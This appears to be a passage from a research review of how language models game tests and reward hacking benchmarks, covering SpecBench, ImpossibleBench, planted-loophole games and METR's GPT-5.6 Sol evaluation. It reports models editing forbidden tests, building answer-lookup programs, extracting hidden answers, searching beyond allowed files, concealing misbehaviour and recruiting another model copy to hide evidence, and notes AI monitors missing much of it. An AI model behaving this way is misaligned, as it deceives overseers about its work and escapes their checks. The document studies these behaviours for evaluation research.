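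In another case, one language model wrote programming puzzles meant to require particular skills, and a second model labelled the skills each puzzle needed. The aim was to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of skills. When the archive started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments to simple scripts, claiming that the scripts required skills such as tree traversal. The second model copied these claims into its labels, so the archive appeared to fill with varied puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

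Dharna and colleagues describe the first model as lying. But its prompt had named the skills the puzzle should include, so the model may have described the puzzle it was asked for and then failed to write it. Researchers need controlled tests to distinguish inability from exploitation.

### Visible and held-out tests

Coding agents can write more code than developers have time to read, so developers often rely on automated tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how misleading these tests can be. Its 30 programming tasks range from a parser for a data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each task, agents receive a written specification and visible tests that each check a single feature.

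A held-out set of tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables, another might group rows, and a held-out test might do both in one query. The specification required these combinations, and the reference solution for each task passed both sets. The researchers defined the reward hacking gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of held-out tests passed.

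Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had smaller gaps on average, but even the strongest had a gap above zero. Zhao and colleagues conclude that less capable models tend to hack more.

The gap alone doesn't support that conclusion. The visible scores were all close to 100%, so ranking models by their gaps is much like ranking them by their held-out scores, which measure how well their programs worked. A weak model can have a large gap without exploiting anything, because it may be able to write individual features but not make them work together.

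Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that failures to combine features were much more common, especially in weaker models. One model-written database had separate code for each kind of query. It passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. The researchers don't regard this failure as deliberate, although it counts towards the gap between visible and held-out test scores.

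OpenAI's Codex, a strong agent, produced one unmistakable exploit when it had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that only looked them up. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program managing the run kept the table because it chose between versions by their scores on the visible tests.

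To help separate inability from a lack of incentive, Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the visible set. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could already combine the features but had no reason to before. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed. The researchers suspect these combinations were too difficult for the agents.

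The worst gaps occurred on large programs. For every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points, although program length explained only about a fifth of the variation. More search didn't reliably reduce the gaps, and in several settings the most severe ones grew as the agents kept revising their programs.

### Planted exploits

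Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave models playing text-based games access to a simulated file system with planted loopholes. In single-player games, the model might find a file containing the solution, or source code with a bug that made winning easier. In two-player games, it might find its opponent's instructions or a file that let it add text to what the opponent read. A program recorded each use of a loophole, so nobody had to judge the transcripts.

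The researchers made three games harder in stages by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi, and shuffling a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. For most of the five models and three games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty.

Task difficulty complicates predictions about more capable models. A puzzle that is hard for one model may be easy for a stronger one, so the stronger model may exploit fewer loopholes on a fixed set of games. If people then give it harder tasks, its hack rate may rise again.

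All five models used the loopholes less when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and even less when it explicitly forbade hacking, but the rates did not fall to zero. Pressuring the models had little effect, though Claude and Gemini hacked less when the prompt threatened to replace them if they lost.

Roth and colleagues then tested 12 models on a wider set of 21 games. Average hack rates ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%. The table shows the four lowest and two highest rates, along with how often each model won games in which it did not hack.

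| Model | Average hack rate | Win rate without hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.0% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.0% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.9% | 56.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 28.5% | 50.7% |

Skill at the games did not predict the hack rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 had the highest win rates of all 12 models, but GLM-5.1 hacked almost three times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemma had by far the lowest win rate and one of the lowest hack rates.

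GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini come closest to a comparison of sizes within one family, and their averages were nearly equal. The smaller model exploited bugs more often (40% versus 28%), but each model had 25 runs on these games, so the difference is only three runs. The larger model used each two-player loophole once, and the smaller model never used them.

The detection program can show that a model used a loophole but not why. The prompts for the 21 games told models to follow the rules but did not forbid reading other files, so a model that opened the solution out of curiosity counted as hacking. A weak model might also trigger a bug by accident. In the Tower of Hanoi, the planted bug allowed a larger disk to go on top of a smaller one, which is an easy mistake to make. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the method to 89 coding tasks, with prompts that give increasing detail about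 the planted exploit.

### Tests that honest work cannot pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two established coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written specification. In one version, a test might require a function to return 3 when the specification implies 2. Another version kept the original test and added one that contradicted it, so that no consistent function could pass both. The prompt told the model to follow the specification and not to change the tests, so a model that followed these instructions should score 0%.

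The two benchmarks were LiveCodeBench, which has short algorithmic problems, and SWE-bench, which has bugs from real software projects. On the version of SWE-bench with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of the impossible tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. The eight models averaged 38%. GPT-4.1 cheated so rarely that the researchers could collect only 13 examples from two set-ups.

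Zhong and colleagues report that more capable models generally cheated more, though not within every family. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. These models also differed in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, which the prompt had forbidden. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as creating an object that counted as equal to any text or returning different outputs for the same input on successive calls. Making the tests read-only stopped the edits but not the other methods. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks.

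The wording of the prompt sometimes mattered more than the choice of model. On LiveCodeBench with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of tasks under the loosest prompt, which asked it to follow the specification and pass all tests. It cheated on 1% under the strictest prompt, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The same change reduced o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt's two instructions were incompatible, so a model could reasonably misunderstand which one mattered. The SWE-bench results above are better evidence of deliberate gaming because they came from a strict prompt.

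On SWE-bench, models could submit several attempts and received feedback after each failure. When the researchers let them end the task by flagging it for human review, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The OpenAI models apparently cheated partly because the original setup gave them no accepted way to give up.

### Why the measures disagree

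These benchmarks can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose a weak model never uses a loophole, a strong model uses one whenever it can't solve a task, and both pass every visible test. The weak model passes only 60% of the held-out tests because the features it builds often fail when used together. The strong model fully solves 90 of 100 tasks and exploits the tests in the other ten, where it fails every held-out test.

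| Measure | Weak but honest model | Strong but opportunistic model |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between visible and held-out tests | 40 points | 10 points |
| Use of planted exploits on the same tasks | 0% | 10% |
| Impossible tests passed | 0% | 100% |

The weak model looks much worse by the first measure, although it never exploited anything. The other two measures correctly show that the strong model is the one that games tests, but they give very different rates. This is because the model needs a loophole only when it gets stuck, which always happens on impossible tasks but not always on tasks with planted exploits.

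The same model can cheat at very different rates on different tests. Only o3 appears in both the ImpossibleBench results by Zhong and colleagues and the leaderboard by Roth and colleagues. It cheated on 49% of ImpossibleBench's contradictory SWE-bench tasks but hacked in only 16% of the leaderboard's game runs. GPT-5's rate varied even more within ImpossibleBench. When the researchers changed a single expected answer, it cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks.

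Models used planted exploits more in harder games, whereas Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The likely reason is that the games became harder to win honestly while the loophole stayed just as easy to use. In SWE-bench, a model has to understand the software before it can cheat, so a complicated project makes both the honest solution and the exploit harder. The impossible version has no honest solution, so only the difficulty of the exploit matters.

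### Evidence from capability evaluations

The benchmarks above were built to catch gaming, but evaluators also encounter it when measuring something else. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. According to Roth and colleagues, METR found that o3 hacked in 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Zhong and colleagues describe one exploit in which a model changed the timing function so that the scoring program recorded a false result.

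A year later, such behaviour made one of METR's main measurements almost meaningless. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. METR (2026) detected cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

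| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimate is so sensitive because it depends on the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves six, fails six and cheats on eight. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those eight tasks are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. The model's estimated time horizon can therefore be below, at or above the length of these tasks, depending on how cheating is counted.

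METR does not consider any of its three figures robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos by that measure. But this method can underestimate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task may also have been able to solve it honestly. METR also notes that prompts and task instructions can affect the cheating rate.

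More recent models may have reversed the upward trend. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) counted violations on five benchmarks for agents and found that they generally became more common with successive releases. The rates then fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both released in September 2026, and fell most on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. The paper treats these rates as descriptive because they depend on which exploits each task allows, and because test conditions, such as access to the internet or to a project's past versions, differed between models.

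Even a real fall in detected violations could have two causes: models may have become more honest, or their exploits may have become harder to detect. METR raised the second possibility in its June report, writing that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour in future models could make it more concerned. When Zhong and colleagues used Claude models to review SWE-bench transcripts that certainly contained cheating, the models flagged only 42% to 65% of them. At a detection rate of 50%, a true violation rate of 40% would appear as 20%.

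Other recent models still gamed tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave coding models hard, unfamiliar problems in software projects after blocking known ways to look up the answer. Nearly every model tried to look it up anyway instead of working it out. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, and some went on to search the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. These attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, much as in the games used by Roth and colleagues. The study excluded GPT models because they were incompatible with its testing software.

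*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against combining rates from different tests or using them to infer an effect of scale. The models tested differ in training, prompting and architecture as well as size. Training alone may have a large effect. In one benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tests in 0.6% of cases, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, the same model with additional reinforcement learning. Size cannot explain this difference because the two models are the same size, but the survey considers the comparison only suggestive.

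### Not knowing the intent, or knowing it and taking the loophole

If the designer's intent is unclear to a model, the model should improve when someone explains it. Several of these results fit this. GPT-5 almost stopped cheating on LiveCodeBench once the prompt included instructions for handling a faulty test. The models that Roth and colleagues tested also used fewer loopholes when the prompt ruled them out, and some may have treated reading the files as allowed until then. In a milder example, the database agent in SpecBench combined features successfully once the visible tests required it to.

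However, this evidence is also compatible with a model that already knew the intent. An explicit ban informs the model and makes the instruction more prominent, so a model trained to follow instructions might obey the ban even if it had previously used the loophole knowing it was unwelcome.

Cases in which a model breaks an instruction it was clearly given are better evidence of knowledge. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was told not to modify the tests, but when it found a faulty one, it reversed what the test checked and added a comment arguing that the new version was correct. The comment may have been an excuse, or the model may have sincerely been trying to fix a mistake, but in either case it did not follow the instruction.

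Roth and colleagues also examined the reasoning that models wrote before acting. In some cases, a model acknowledged the rules of the game, considered an honest approach and chose the loophole instead. This is fairly direct evidence that the model could represent the intended behaviour. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect the process that produced an answer, and selected examples can't show how often models reason this way.

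They also cite repeated exploits as evidence that the hacking was deliberate. In runs of ten Wordle games with a shared memory, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again, and an accidental exploit would be unlikely to recur so regularly. But the repetition doesn't establish that the first exploit was deliberate, since a model might find the solution by chance and then remember where it was.

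The repeated hacking does not show that one hack makes a model more likely to hack again, although Roth and colleagues call the behaviour "addictive". If half of all runs used a model that always hacks and half used a model that never does, the overall rate would be 50%, but the chance of another hack after the first would be 100%, even though the first had no effect. To measure the effect of an earlier hack, researchers would have to compare the same model with and without that hack in its memory.

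In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR concluded from its own observations and incidents shared by OpenAI that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. In one incident, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. Concealment is hard to explain by ignorance of people's intent, because it suggests that the model has some information about what they would object to. METR nonetheless found it reassuring that the behaviour was overt enough for OpenAI to detect and report.

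A model might also game tests out of habit. *Coding or Cheating?* interprets the searches for existing answers as a shortcut that models learned in training environments where the answers were available. If so, the habit would persist where no answers were available, whether or not the model could state the designer's intent. The study did not retrain any models to test this explanation, but the difference between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero is consistent with it. Controlled training runs by Beigi and colleagues are also consistent with it, since a better reward reduced the models' use of exploits but the models still understood them.

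### Objections to the evidence

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the quality of research on reward hacking and seven other properties. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. They rated the evidence for reward hacking as "weakly plausible", meaning that it supports the claim but has serious limitations. The rating is not an estimate of probability.

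The rating is based on two studies. In one, reasoning models played chess with access to the game's code and sometimes gamed the task. Uuk and colleagues criticise the study's prompts, imprecise definition and small number of prompt variations. In the other, researchers trained language models on a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. The models then rewrote their own reward functions in fewer than 1% of cases, although they had not been trained to do so. Further training did not eliminate this behaviour, but the training sequence that produced it might never arise in practice.

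The review did not rate the newer benchmarks, but many of its objections apply to them. People rarely leave a puzzle's solution in a nearby file or deliberately write software tests that contradict the specification. GPT-5's fall from 92% to 1% also confirms how strongly a researcher's choice of prompt can affect the result. METR, however, found cheating while trying to measure ability, so its results are less open to the objection that researchers created the behaviour they were looking for. Its tasks are still tests, though, and not ordinary work.

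Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that does this might treat a loophole as part of the puzzle and exploit it more readily than in real work, or it might behave better because it expects someone to check. Without comparable measurements from everyday use, researchers can't tell whether benchmarks overestimate or underestimate the problem.

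Uuk and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose influential studies, which probably favours striking positive results, and that their conclusions cover only systems available up to mid-2025. Their rating therefore predates GPT-5.6 Sol and the apparent improvement in the models released in September 2026.
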